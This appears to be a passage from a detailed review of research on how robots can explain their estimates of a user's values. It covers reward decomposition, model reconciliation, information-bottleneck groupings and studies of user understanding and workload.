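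The attention checks offer a little indirect evidence. Seven of the 56 players who saw only proposals failed them, as did six of the 53 who got brief explanations and six of the 58 who got full ones. The longest messages didn't make players noticeably worse at answering questions about the rules and the screen. But the questions were easy for anyone who had passed the test at the start, and a player could get them right while finding the game exhausting.

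Further experiments could distinguish between the two possibilities. One experiment could let players correct the scouts' weights directly. If the full-explanation group then taught the scouts better than the brief group, the coarse yes-or-no answers had probably held it back. Another could keep the yes-or-no answers but use one scout instead of three, which would leave players more attention for each message.

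### Trust

Players rated how confident they were in the scouts and how likely they thought the scouts were to cause harm. Edmonds had predicted that more detailed explanations would raise trust, but Yuan and colleagues found no significant differences between the three groups. They point out that catastrophic mistakes were unlikely and the scouts always reached the destination, so players may have trusted them regardless of the explanations.

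*Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) gives this some support. It found that when the risk is high, people trust a robot more if it adapts its values to theirs. However, that research varied how closely the robot's values matched the person's, not how the robot explained them.

The equal trust ratings are a problem. Without explanations, the scouts had a clearly worse idea of what the players wanted, yet the players seem to have trusted them about as much. Researchers call trust calibrated when it rises and falls with the robot's reliability. If the players' trust had been calibrated to how well the scouts understood them, it should have been lowest in the proposals-only group.

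### Dropped players and missing comparisons

Yuan and colleagues chose the 13 outliers using the same scores that the experiment was meant to compare. They excluded anyone whose score, at any point in the game, fell outside the middle half of the scores by more than 1.5 times the width of that half. This is riskier than excluding people who fail an attention check, because it removes the players for whom an explanation worked unusually well or badly. It also makes the remaining scores more uniform, so differences between groups reach statistical significance more easily.

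The study excluded four outliers from the proposals-only group, two from the brief group and seven from the full group. If the long messages confused most of those seven, excluding them made the full explanations look better than they were. The large gap in players' knowledge between full explanations and none would probably remain if the outliers were included, but the smaller lead of full explanations over brief ones might disappear.

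The wording adapted to each player's satisfaction ratings, so two people in the same group could read rather different texts, and no group received fixed wording for comparison. The 2022 experiment did not test Edmonds's prediction that the shortened, "ritualized" messages would inform players as well as the ordinary ones while producing more trust and satisfaction.

Yuan and colleagues also left the effect on task performance for later work, although the game kept a running score weighted by the player's mission. A better estimate should lead to better plans, but an improved ranking doesn't guarantee a higher score, because the size of the weights matters too. Fernandes and Sardinha gave players real-time explanations in an established test of human-agent teamwork and found no statistically significant improvement in performance. They suggest from early results that any benefit may depend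 on the player's expertise.

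## What an explanation can contain: weights, groupings and differences

The full explanations in the scout game combined a plan's gains and losses with the weights behind it, so the experiment couldn't show which part players learned from. Other researchers have tested different kinds of content separately, mostly between 2017 and 2023.

Suppose that midway through a game the scouts' estimate is 0.45 for saving time, 0.30 for bombs (investigating the suspicious devices), 0.20 for exploration and 0.05 for resources. They could report it to the player in at least four ways.

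| Form | Message | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | Time 0.45, bombs 0.30, exploration 0.20, resources 0.05 | Nothing |
| Top two | Time 0.45, bombs 0.30 | How exploration and resources share the other 0.25 |
| Grouping | Finding out what is on the map 0.50, time 0.45, resources 0.05 | How bombs and exploration share the 0.50 |
| Difference | Bombs 0.30 and exploration 0.20, not the reverse | Nothing, if she had only those two wrong |

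Researchers call a grouping like the one in the table an abstraction. It works unless a choice depends on the details it leaves out. Suppose a device plan and an exploring plan do equally well on time and resources. The device plan scores 0.8 for bombs and 0.2 for exploration, while the exploring plan scores 0.3 and 0.8. By the scouts' weights, these two goals add 0.28 to the device plan's score and 0.25 to the exploring plan's, so the scouts propose the device plan. A player who knows only the group's total weight would probably split it evenly, giving each goal 0.25. She would then calculate 0.25 for the device plan and 0.275 for the exploring plan, so the proposal would surprise her.

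The top two weights would have let her predict this choice correctly. They wouldn't help her predict what a scout does when it has to choose between unexplored tiles and gold, because she wouldn't know that exploration counts four times as much as resources. The grouping could also mislead her. Its total of 0.50 is larger than the weight on time, so she might wrongly conclude that the scouts give less weight to speed than to bombs.

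The difference is the shortest complete message, but the scouts can send it only if they know what the player believes. Sanneman and Shah also listed demonstrations, in which the robot acts on its reward function while the person watches, and reward decomposition, which explains a particular action.

### Splitting a plan's score by goal

Reward decomposition splits the reward a robot expects from an action into the amount that comes from each goal. The device plan gets 0.24 from bombs and 0.04 from exploration, while the exploring plan gets 0.09 and 0.16. So the device plan is 0.15 ahead on bombs and 0.12 behind on exploration. A player who sees these numbers learns why the scouts chose the device plan and that the choice was close. She couldn't have learned either from the weights alone.

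Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on people in the autumn of 2018. Their agent had learned a simple war game by trial and error. Agents of this type usually learn one number for each action, Q(s,a), which predicts the total reward they will collect from then on if they take action a in state s. This agent learned a separate prediction for each type of reward c and added them up:

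Q(s,a) = Σ Q_c(s,a)

After every move in training, it adjusted each prediction towards what had just happened:

new Q_c(s,a) = (1 − α) · Q_c(s,a) + α · [R_c(s,a) + γ · Q_c(s′,a′)]

R_c is the reward of type c that the agent has just received, and Q_c(s′,a′) is its prediction for the next move. The constant α, here 0.1, sets the size of the adjustment, and γ, here 0.9, makes later rewards count less than immediate ones. The agent then picks the action with the highest sum. A bar chart of the parts of this sum therefore shows the figures the agent used to choose.

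In the game, the agent's tank attacked one of four objects on a map. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points when friends were harmed. The 124 participants were mostly students, and none had majored in computer science or taken an AI course. For each of 14 decisions, they predicted the agent's target before seeing what it did. One group then saw reward bars, another saw saliency maps (heat maps of the parts of the input that most affected the agent's predictions), a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither.

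Anderson and colleagues graded each participant's written description of how the agent worked. People who had seen both saliency maps and reward bars scored significantly higher than people who had seen neither. When the groups were pooled, those who had seen reward bars also scored significantly higher than those who hadn't, while the benefit of saliency maps fell just short of significance.

The bars also revealed a mistake that was not visible in the agent's behaviour. During training, the agent had sometimes attacked at random, including its own side, and it still predicted that harm after the random attacks had stopped. So its bars for damage to friends were strongly negative even when it was attacking an enemy, although it hardly ever attacked a friend. Only eight of the roughly 60 participants who had seen reward bars noticed this, and nobody in the other groups did.

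How well people predicted the agent's next move depended on the decision. None of the six reward types concerned enemy tanks, so the agent ignored tanks unless nothing else was left to attack. Most people expected it to attack a tank that threatened a friendly city. On the three maps with an enemy tank, both groups with reward bars predicted better than both groups without them. But at three other decisions, people who had seen both explanations were the least accurate, and people who had seen none were the most accurate. Some of those with both explanations tried to account for everything they had seen, when the simple rule of attacking the weakest enemy would have given the right answer.

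Participants with reward bars rated the task as more mentally demanding on the NASA-TLX than participants with saliency maps alone, by about half a standard deviation. Anderson and colleagues left the group without explanations out of that comparison, so it does not show how much effort bars add compared with no explanation. Participants with both explanations also felt more time pressure than the sum of the separate effects of bars and maps.

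A value estimate is hard to check from a decomposition because each bar multiplies the weight the robot gives a goal by how much the action contributes to that goal. A short bar for resources may mean that the scouts put little weight on gold or that there is no gold nearby, and the player would have to compare bars across several proposals to tell which. Decomposition is therefore better suited to justifying a plan than to reporting the estimate. Anderson and colleagues' agent also had a fixed reward function that nobody was trying to correct, so their experiment didn't test whether the bars help users find errors in a robot's estimate of their values.

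### Giving only what the listener is missing

Reward bars don't adapt to how well the user already knows the robot. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) takes the user's knowledge into account by comparing the robot's model of the task with the person's. Each model includes the current situation, the goal, and what each action requires, does and costs. People ask for an explanation when the robot's plan is the best one in its own model but not in theirs. The robot should then correct their model just enough to make its plan the best one there too.

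Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of Fetch, a warehouse-style robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple over. Someone who wants a block moved expects the robot to pick it up, drive and put it down, but the robot also tucks its arm. The person's model is missing three facts: driving requires a tucked arm, driving requires a lowered torso, and tucking the arm also lowers the torso. The robot could list all three, but it only needs to give the first. Once the person knows that driving requires a tucked arm, the robot's plan is the best one she can think of. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation like this minimally complete. Their algorithm finds it by starting from the person's model and searching for the smallest set of corrections that makes the robot's plan optimal.

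They wrote this for planning problems with fixed goals and predictable actions. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book on this line of research, describes a later extension to Markov decision processes, the standard planning framework in which a reward function defines what the robot is trying to achieve. With this extension, the same idea can apply to weights.

Suppose the player has all four weights wrong and believes they are 0.35 for time, 0.15 for bombs, 0.35 for exploration and 0.15 for resources. She expects the exploring plan, and the scouts propose the device plan. The two plans differ only in bombs and exploration, so the scouts can justify their choice by correcting those two weights to 0.30 and 0.20. She now agrees that the device plan is better. But she still overestimates the weight on resources threefold, and she will be surprised the next time a scout drives past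 a gold brick. The shortest justification of a plan can therefore leave much of her picture of the estimate wrong. (Because the weights add up to 1, the scouts can never correct just one of them, either.)

Minimal explanations can also undo each other. A correction that makes today's plan look right may make yesterday's look wrong again. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore defined a longer kind, the minimally monotonic explanation, which stays valid whatever else the person later learns about the robot's model. It suits a robot that works with the same person for months.

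All of this assumes that the robot knows the person's model and that the person can plan as well as the robot. The second assumption doesn't hold for real people, who may accept every correction and still not see why the plan follows.

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation – An Empirical Study* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people explain things this way themselves. Participants took the robot's part in a search-and-rescue task and explained 12 routes to a teammate with an outdated map by marking corrections on it. Twelve participants got no instructions about length, and most of their explanations listed every difference between the maps. When the researchers asked another 10 to use as little information as possible, most explanations included only the minimal set of corrections. The full list was easy to give because the maps had few differences and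 nobody was in a hurry. Many participants also added reasons in their own words, and they were surer that the map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient.

### Working out what someone has missed from what she does

A robot can rarely observe a person's model directly, so it has to infer it. *Explanation-based Reward Coaching to Improve Human Performance via Reinforcement Learning* (Tabrez, Agrawal and Hayes, 2019) presents RARE, a system that infers a person's reward function. RARE assumes that a person who plays badly is reasoning well but has an incomplete idea of what earns reward.

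The simplest example is a grid with a reward of 10 in one corner and 100 in another. Someone who walks straight to the 10 probably doesn't know about the 100. RARE generalizes this inference by dividing the true reward function into parts and considering every combination of parts that the person might know. For each combination, it predicts how someone with that knowledge would act and compares the prediction with what she has done. The best match is its estimate of what she knows. It then simulates adding each missing part and picks the one that would most improve her result. If speaking up is worth the interruption, the robot fills in a sentence template with the move she is about to make, the failure it will lead to and the part of the reward function responsible.

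Twenty-six people tried this in a colour version of Sudoku, which they solved together with a robot arm. No row could contain the same colour twice, and blocks of the same colour could not touch. When a player picked up a block that would make the puzzle impossible, the robot interrupted before the player placed it. Ten players heard only that the move would cause failure, and ten also heard which rule it would break. The other six made no such mistakes, so they heard no warning. Eight of the ten games with unexplained warnings still ended in failure, compared with two of the ten with explained warnings. Chance would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time. Several players ignored the unexplained warning because their move looked legal to them.

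The result is striking for such a small study, but the study only compared giving people one reason with giving them none. No participant heard the full rules again when they made a mistake, so the study doesn't show that a targeted correction works better than a complete explanation. RARE also has two limits that matter for more complex tasks. It detects only rewards the person has missed, not ones they have imagined, and the number of combinations doubles with each part added to the reward function. The Sudoku task had three parts, which gave eight combinations, but ten parts would give 1,024.

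Sending only the difference is harder when the robot is the one learning. In Sudoku, the robot knows the true reward and infers from the player's moves what she is missing. When a robot estimates a user's values, the user knows the true values, and she acts on them, not on what she thinks the robot has estimated. If she rejects the device plan, she may have misunderstood the scouts' weights, or she may understand them and disagree. RARE's method would treat her disagreement as ignorance and correct her. To send only the difference, the scouts would need separate evidence of what she believes about their weights, such as her slider settings.

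### Measuring whether a person has understood a reward function

Anderson and colleagues graded written descriptions by hand, which is slow and hard to repeat in another task. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah used two measures that a computer can calculate. For feature ranking, the person puts the features in order of importance. Her order implies a set of comparisons between pairs, such as time above bombs, and so does the true reward function. The score is the number of comparisons that appear in both sets divided by the number that appear in either:

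FR = |W_H ∩ W_GT| / |W_H ∪ W_GT|

W_H is the person's set of comparisons and W_GT is the true set. The scouts' estimate gives six comparisons. A player who ranks exploration above bombs but gets the rest right shares five of them. The two sets together contain seven distinct comparisons, so she scores 5/7, or 0.71. Like Kendall's τ, this measure does not depend on how far apart the weights are.

For best demonstration, the person shows how she would do the task if she wanted what the robot wants. The score depends on how much reward her attempt ξ^H loses compared with the best possible attempt ξ*, as a share of what the worst possible attempt ξ⁻ would lose:

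BD = 1 − [R(ξ*) − R(ξ^H)] / [R(ξ*) − R(ξ⁻)]

Suppose the same player chooses the exploring plan, which is worth 0.03 less than the device plan. If the device plan is the best available and the worst is 0.40 below it, she scores 1 − 0.03/0.40, or about 0.93. The mistake that lost her almost a third of the points in feature ranking has little effect here because the two plans are nearly equal in value. It would lower her score more on a map where missing a bomb was much more serious.

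Sanneman proposed four measures of this general kind and tested them on people. Factor analysis, which finds scores that rise and fall together, separated the measures into two components. Feature alignment is how similar the person's features and weights are to the robot's, and policy alignment is how similar the resulting behaviour is. Knowing the weights is therefore partly separate from knowing what the robot will do, as Sanneman and Shah had warned in 2021. A study that measures only one can't show that an explanation produced the other.

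### Which kinds of content worked best

*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (Sanneman and Shah, 2022) compared a broad range of content types, using reward functions with different numbers of features. More features meant higher workload and poorer understanding. Giving people the reward information directly worked well regardless of the number of features, but giving them all or nearly all of it was also associated with higher workload.

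Abstractions supported understanding better than every approach except direct information. When there were many features, they were also associated with lower workload and better ratings from participants. It makes sense that these benefits depend on the number of features, because grouping two of the scouts' four goals shortens the list by only one entry, and the player has to learn what the group stands for. Sorting a dozen goals into four groups would shorten it by eight.

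However, direct information has an advantage on tests like feature ranking, as it did on the slider questions in the scout game, because people can copy the answer. Copying helps less on tests like best demonstration, where the person has to turn the weights into a plan. Direct weights are therefore the obvious choice for a user who needs to find a wrong number, but knowing the numbers is weaker evidence that she can predict the robot's behaviour.

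Sanneman's 2023 thesis extended the comparison to busier settings. One set of experiments varied how many tasks people had to do while receiving the explanation, and another varied how many robots shared the work. In all the experiments, more direct and complete information again came with a higher workload. Abstractions looked like a promising compromise, but only if they suited the task, the situation and the user. For example, grouping bombs with exploration might help a player if the two can be treated alike in the mission, but mislead the player if they conflict.

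Less expectedly, people rated the scenarios with more robots more positively. Sanneman suggests that when more robots share a job, each can have a simpler plan that doesn't depend on the others, and several simple plans may be easier to follow than a few complicated ones. The ratings reflect people's opinions of the scenarios, not how well they understood them. Still, they are weak evidence against the idea that players in the scout game struggled simply because three scouts were sending messages, although the scouts' plans did depend on one another.

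### Newer comparisons

Work from 2025 and 2026 complicates the case for showing the reward function directly. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) asked people who choose reward functions for training AI agents to pick the ones that would improve an agent's behaviour. With only the reward functions, they succeeded 65% of the time on average, and 55% of them did no better than chance. Adding a score for how well each function matched the intended preferences raised the average to 93%. Three participants got everything right without the score, so some people can read a reward function well enough. Participants commonly complained that the score alone was insufficient, and 73% preferred a version that added a visual display. Choosing between reward functions differs from understanding one robot's estimate, but the results suggest that a complete formula may leave even a technical user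 unsure how the robot will behave.

How much an explanation should contain may also depend on how clear the situation is. In *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?*, people diagnosed spacecraft faults with advice from an AI system. The more advanced explanations improved their performance most when the diagnosis was uncertain. That advice concerned faults rather than anyone's values, but a scout choosing between two nearly equal plans faces similar uncertainty. A player may need to see more of the weights in that case than when one plan is clearly better.

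All four forms of the scouts' estimate leave out how sure the scouts are. Merker and colleagues' robot arm named the feature it was uncertain about, in ordinary language, before it asked for more demonstrations. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) used a similar message with a robot that asks people which of its possible behaviours they prefer. Its 12 participants found teaching easier and rated their understanding higher when they knew which feature was unclear, but they didn't feel significantly better able to express what they wanted.

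Some of them disliked having their attention directed to a single feature. One preferred to balance the features without guidance. Another wasn't sure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others, which was unclear from the robot's message because it named one feature without giving the weights needed for comparison.

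## How much detail to give: understanding measured against workload

A robot that groups features to shorten an explanation has to decide how many groups to use and which ones to put in each. A designer could compare the 15 ways to group the scouts' four goals by hand, but there are more than four million ways to group twelve goals.

Sanneman and colleagues therefore had a computer choose the groups. They used the information bottleneck, a method that Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek published in 1999 for finding short descriptions that keep only what helps to predict something else. Call the thing to describe X, its description Z, and the quantity to predict Y. If a robot is explaining which parts of a building its user wants it to visit, X is a place, Y is the reward for being there, and Z is the group in which the explanation puts that place. The method looks for groups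 that maximise

I(Y;Z) − β I(X;Z)

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits that someone learns about one quantity by hearing the other. One bit settles a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. I(Y;Z) is the informativeness of the explanation, or how much a place's group reveals about that place's reward. I(X;Z) is its complexity, or how much the group reveals about which place it is. The constant β sets how much each bit of complexity counts against the explanation, and is unrelated to the earlier β, which measured how reliably people choose.

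Ordinary words involve a similar compromise. "Crimson" describes a colour more precisely than "red", but a language with a separate word for every shade would be hard to learn. Researchers who studied colour names in many languages found that the names come close to the best possible balance of informativeness and complexity. That gave Sanneman and colleagues some reason to hope that the same balance would suit explanations.

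### Eight places and the price of describing them

Suppose a robot's map has eight places, all equally likely to come up, with estimated rewards of 0, 0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8, 1 and 1. If every place belongs to exactly one group, the complexity of the explanation is

−Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

where p(z) is the share of the places in group z. A single group costs 0 bits, two equal groups cost 1 bit, and four cost 2.

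Distortion is the error left when someone predicts the reward from the group alone. Her best guess is the group's average reward, so distortion is the average squared difference between that guess and the true value:

D = average of (guess − reward)²

With one group she guesses 0.5 everywhere. She is off by 0.5 for four of the places and by 0.3 for the other four, so the distortion is (0.25 + 0.09)/2 = 0.17.

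| Grouping | Complexity | Informativeness | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight together | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0.17 |
| The four lowest and the four highest | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.01 |
| Four pairs of equal value | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 |
| Every place separately | 3 bits | 2 bits | 0 |
| Two groups, each with one place of every value | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0.17 |
| The 0s with the 1s, and the 0.2s with the 0.8s | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.17 |

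The first bit removes almost all the user's error if the robot uses it well, and the second removes the little that remains. The third wastes her effort, because it only distinguishes places with the same reward. A short explanation can also be useless, because a bad split into two groups takes as much effort to understand as a good one but doesn't reduce her error.

The last row shows why Sanneman and colleagues judged explanations by distortion rather than informativeness. Someone who hears that a place is in the group with the 0s and 1s has ruled out half the possible values, so she has gained one bit of information. But her best guess is still 0.5. Informativeness doesn't take into account that mistaking 0 for 1 is worse than mistaking 0 for 0.2.

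The best number of groups also depends on the measure. If the robot maximises informativeness minus β times complexity, it should use the four pairs when β is below 1 and a single group when β is above 1, so two groups are never the single best choice. If it minimises distortion plus a penalty for each bit, two groups, low and high, are best for any penalty between 0.01 and 0.16.

The same calculation works for weights, with the scouts' four goals as the places and their weights of 0.45, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.05 as the rewards. Reporting all four takes 2 bits. Merging bombs and exploration reduces this to 1.5 bits, with a distortion of about 0.001, the lowest for any pair. Yet this grouping misled the player about the device plan, because the two plans were so close that an error of 0.05 in each merged weight reversed her prediction. Distortion averages the error over everything the reward function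 covers, while a user usually needs to be right about one choice. The method also merges goals because their weights are similar, even if the goals have nothing in common that a robot could name in a sentence.

### Two experiments with heat maps

Sanneman and colleagues ran two online experiments to test whether people experience complexity as workload and whether distortion makes them misunderstand the reward. In the first, the reward depended on a robot's position in a five-by-five grid, where each square was worth between −1 and 1. In one version of the grid, the values fell gradually with distance from the best square, and in the other they were random.

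In the second experiment, the reward depended on the colour of the samples that a robot collected, with 122 colours in all. One version simply gave bluer colours a higher value. For the other, the researchers cut the range of blue into eight bands and gave the bands jumbled values, so that two almost identical shades could be worth 0.5 and −0.5. (These are values of places and colours, not weights on goals such as saving time, so applying the results to a list of weights takes an extra step.)

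The explanations were heat maps that divided the squares or colours into one to eight regions and gave one value for each. More complex good groupings have less distortion, so a study that used only good groupings couldn't have separated the effects of complexity and distortion. The researchers therefore also generated maps that were good at predicting something irrelevant, such as a square's column or the amount of red in a colour. A map of vertical strips can have as many regions as a good map and still reveal little about the reward.

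Each participant saw one map for each version of the reward, and the researchers balanced the order across participants. After each map, participants did the feature-ranking and best-demonstration tests and filled in the NASA-TLX. The grid survey was taken by 51 people and the colour survey by 47. The researchers excluded those who failed attention checks or left answers incomplete, which left 45 in each survey.

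The table gives rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1 like Kendall's τ.

| Reward | Distortion and feature ranking | Distortion and best demonstration | Complexity and workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, gradual | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (not significant) |
| Grid, random | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Colours, gradual | −0.47 | weak, not significant | 0.24 (not significant) |
| Colours, jumbled | −0.40 | weak, not significant | 0.18 (not significant) |

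Distortion predicted people's feature rankings in all four cases. The correlation in the gradual grid is high enough to raise doubts about what it measures. People could see the map while they ranked the squares, so anyone who copied its values correctly got a score that depended only on the map. The experiment shows that people can read a heat map and that a more accurate map gives them more accurate answers. It doesn't show what they would remember once the map was gone, which matters if a robot explains itself only once.

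In the best demonstration task, people in the grid experiment could plan their path directly on the map. In the colour experiment, the heat map covered a chart of colours, and people had to look up each sample's colour and copy its value onto a separate grid. Sanneman and colleagues suggest this extra step may be why the correlation disappeared. They also found that some people with completely uninformative colour maps picked the best path by luck, which would weaken any correlation.

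The evidence that complexity raises workload is weaker. All four correlations were positive, but only the one for the random grid was significant. The other three don't rule out an effect, because with 45 people, a measured correlation of 0.23 is compatible with a true one anywhere from slightly below zero to almost 0.5.

Bits may also be an incomplete measure of how hard a map is to read. A good two-region map of the gradual grid has one patch of high values and one of low values, while in the random grid the high squares are scattered across the board. Both maps can take about one bit, but most people would surely find the scattered one harder to read, and each added region would make it harder still. This would fit the stronger correlation in the random grid, although the researchers didn't test it.

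Sanneman and colleagues then pooled the two versions within each experiment, using a model that accounted for some people tending to give higher workload ratings than others. Complexity now predicted workload in both experiments. In the grid task, predicted workload started at 79.8 points for a map with a single region and rose by 33.5 points per bit. In the colour task, it started at 156.2 and rose by 39.4 per bit. The colour task with no detail was therefore about as demanding as the grid task with a little over two bits. Different people did the two experiments, and the tasks differed in more than the display, but the comparison suggests that a designer could help users more by putting the explanation where they need it than by reducing its detail.

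The pooled results for understanding agreed with the separate correlations. Distortion predicted the feature-ranking measure in both experiments, but it predicted the best-demonstration measure only in the grid experiment.

A robot could use lines like these to decide how much to tell someone. Sanneman and colleagues propose starting from the highest acceptable workload, finding the complexity that produces it, and choosing the grouping with the least distortion at that complexity. If a designer set the workload limit at 130 points in the grid task, the maximum complexity on the line would be 1.5 bits, enough for two equal regions but not for three. This is only a rough guide for an individual user, because the line describes an average and the modest correlations mean that people's ratings varied a great deal at any given complexity.

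Another obstacle to using the method on a real robot is that the researchers calculated the groups from the true reward function. They warn that distortion would rise without it. This matters less for a robot that reports its own value estimate, because it can calculate distortion from that estimate. But zero distortion would then mean only that the user could learn exactly what the robot believes, even if the robot is wrong.

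The exact version of the method also slows down considerably as the number of places grows, so a robot in a real building would need an approximation. Sanneman and colleagues expect existing approximations to work. Their participants could study each map for as long as they liked and had nothing else to attend to, unlike the coffee teacher or a player with three scouts.

### Explanations that made the work easier

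The workload questions in these experiments were about how hard it was to understand the values on the map. Someone with a single-region map had almost nothing to understand and could rank all the squares as equal. But if a person needs the information for a task and the robot doesn't explain it, she has to work it out herself or guess, which also takes effort. So the experiments don't show that every gain in understanding requires more effort from the user.

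In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to make coffee in a simple Minecraft-style game, using ingredients such as lava and milk from a cow. The kitchen never changed during training. The researchers then moved, removed or blocked an object so that the agent failed. Participants watched a video of the failure and had to work out what had changed.

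The agent has a world model, a network that predicts what its surroundings will look like after each action. Singh and colleagues trained a second network on the same experience in reverse order, so that it predicts what the surroundings looked like before each action. If a user expected the agent to act differently, the first network predicts where the expected action would have led, and the second works back from there to what the agent would have needed to see to choose it. The user sees a picture of this beside what the agent actually saw.

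Of the 70 participants, 37 got these pictures and 33 got only the video and snapshots. Those with the pictures identified the change 65% of the time, compared with 27% for the others and about 6% for guessing. They also reported significantly lower workload and took about as long per problem, roughly 3.6 minutes compared with 3.7. The researchers assigned people to the groups at random, and nobody did the task both ways, so practice can't explain the difference.

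Here, more information clearly came with less effort. But the task suited the explanation unusually well, because the extra pictures let users solve it mostly by comparing images. The overall workload score also includes people's ratings of their own performance, so part of the improvement may come from feeling successful. The pictures showed how the agent expected the kitchen to look, so a user who compared them would learn that the microwave was in the wrong place, but not how much weight the agent gave to speed or spilled milk.

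*Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do* (Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues, 2025) at first seems to add to the evidence that explanations don't increase workload. In this larger study, known as "Eggsbert", 213 people adjusted the settings of an imaginary machine to cook a perfect soft-boiled egg, with five attempts at each egg. The machine had six settings, including the egg's mass and the altitude, and an AI system recommended values that were slightly off.

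Participants first cooked three eggs with only the recommended values. For the next three, they also got an explanation of which settings to leave alone, with a range for each of the others. For an ostrich egg, for example, the explanation gave an egg temperature range of 32 to 34 degrees, and the correct value was 34. The share of perfect eggs rose from 29% to 54%. Average ratings of mental demand fell from 64.8 to 58.6 out of 100, and ratings of effort fell from 64.3 to 57.7. The overall workload score hardly changed, going from 44.8 to 44.1. Chakraborty and colleagues concluded that explanations improved performance without adding to workload.

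The overall score probably understates the improvement. On the NASA-TLX, a high performance rating normally means failure, since doing badly adds to the load. In this study it meant success, and the published averages match a calculation that added this rating to the other five without reversing it. People felt that they did much better with explanations, which raised their workload score. With the performance rating reversed, explanations would lower the overall score from about 49.0 to 42.6, a drop of more than six points instead of less than one.

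However, participants always cooked the eggs without explanations first. By the time they saw an explanation, they had cooked a practice egg and three others, and knew how the sliders worked and what a failed egg looked like. The researchers used a different egg each time so that nobody could reuse the same settings, but people could still get used to the machine. Practice alone seems unlikely to explain the whole increase in perfect eggs, because the explanations revealed so much of the answer, but it could easily explain a six-point fall in mental demand. The researchers could have measured the effect of practice by having one group cook all six eggs without explanations, or by giving half the participants their explanations first.

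A fixed order can also make explanations look worse than they are. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, had 28 clinicians diagnose breast ultrasound images, first alone and then with four versions of an AI system that gave more and more detail. They found that some of the explanations raised stress. But all the clinicians saw the versions in the same order, ten images at a time, and had already judged 40 images before they reached the most detailed one, so tiredness may have caused some of the stress.

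*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, which is closer to the subject of value estimates, also found that people's work felt easier when they were given more information. Their average workload rating was 3.19 with the reward functions alone, 1.96 when they also had a score for how well each function matched the intended preferences, and 1.83 when a visual display was added to the score. With the score, they didn't have to work out what behaviour a formula would produce.

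Better organisation can help in the same way. In *Atlas* (2026), 13 of 14 participants reported less workload when they used a new interface for making sense of long records of AI agents' actions, and the median rating fell from 12.0 to 8.8 out of 20. Participants felt less rushed even though the time limit was the same. The remaining participant said she needed more time to learn the interface, which is mainly a problem for new users.

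Other studies found no change in workload. *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, a dissertation on people who oversee automatic collision avoidance, found that showing them the system's reasoning affected their awareness and performance but not their mental workload. Merker and colleagues point out that their robot-teaching task was too easy and had too little time pressure to reveal much about workload.

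A questionnaire can also miss extra workload that shows up in reading time and memory. *COGAM* (Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues, 2020) compared three ways of charting how a computer model predicts house prices. The simplest was a single bar chart, the fullest had a separate line graph for each of 12 features, and the third mixed bars with a few smoother lines. People took longest to read the fullest charts and remembered them worst. Yet they rated the mental effort about the same for all three, at an average of 5.8 out of 7. Each person saw only one version, and the researchers suspect that everyone found theirs demanding and had nothing to compare it with.

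The fullest charts were also the best for working out how a price would change if a feature changed, a question that people answered with the charts in front of them again. So the right amount of detail depended on whether people had to remember the explanation or could consult it. (Only 398 of the 1,858 people who attempted the study passed its chart-reading test, so these results come from unusually good chart readers.)

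Cutting words doesn't guarantee less effort for the user either. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) found that explaining why an agent did one thing instead of another takes significantly fewer words than explaining the action in full. (BDI agents are programs that choose actions from explicit beliefs, desires and intentions.) The researchers expected the shorter text to lower mental load. But a short answer can leave the user with more to work out, as the two-group split with a distortion of 0.17 does.

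The results suggest that an explanation lowers workload when it replaces work the user would otherwise do, and raises it when she has to read it on top of that work. The scouts' one-sentence reason probably saved players work, while the longer panel, which slowed them down without measurably improving their answers, probably added to it.

Sanneman and colleagues could use their data to test directly whether people found a useful bit less tiring than a useless one, because they had maps of the same complexity with different amounts of distortion. But their workload model included only complexity.

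## Motion, screens and speech as ways to show the estimate

A robot can show people its value estimate by acting on it while they watch. But as Sanneman and Shah noted, its behaviour reveals only the parts of the estimate that matter in the situation at hand. Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) addressed this in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* by letting the robot choose the situation.

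### Choosing situations that reveal the weights

Their example is a self-driving car that has to move into the right-hand lane. An aggressive car and a cautious one merge the same way when the lane is empty. When another car is in the way, the aggressive one speeds up and cuts in front, while the cautious one brakes and merges behind. A future passenger can therefore learn more about the car's weights from one merge in traffic than from any number of merges into an empty lane.

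To pick such situations, the robot needs a model of the person watching. Huang and colleagues assumed that she knows which features count, considers many sets of weights possible, and updates her belief after each example:

P(w | examples) ∝ P(w) · P(example 1 | w) · P(example 2 | w) · …

Here the person infers the robot's weights from its behaviour, just as robots infer weights from people. The robot works out what it would do in each available situation (the driving simulator had 21,216) and shows the example that most raises the modelled observer's belief in the robot's actual weights. It then adds the best second example, and continues until it has shown ten or another would no longer help. The car's weights were fixed, but a learning robot could show its value estimate in the same way.

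The difficult part is P(example | w), which is how plausible the observer would find the behaviour if the robot had weights w. The simplest assumption is that she is exact, so she rules out every set of weights for which the behaviour isn't the best possible and considers the rest equally likely.

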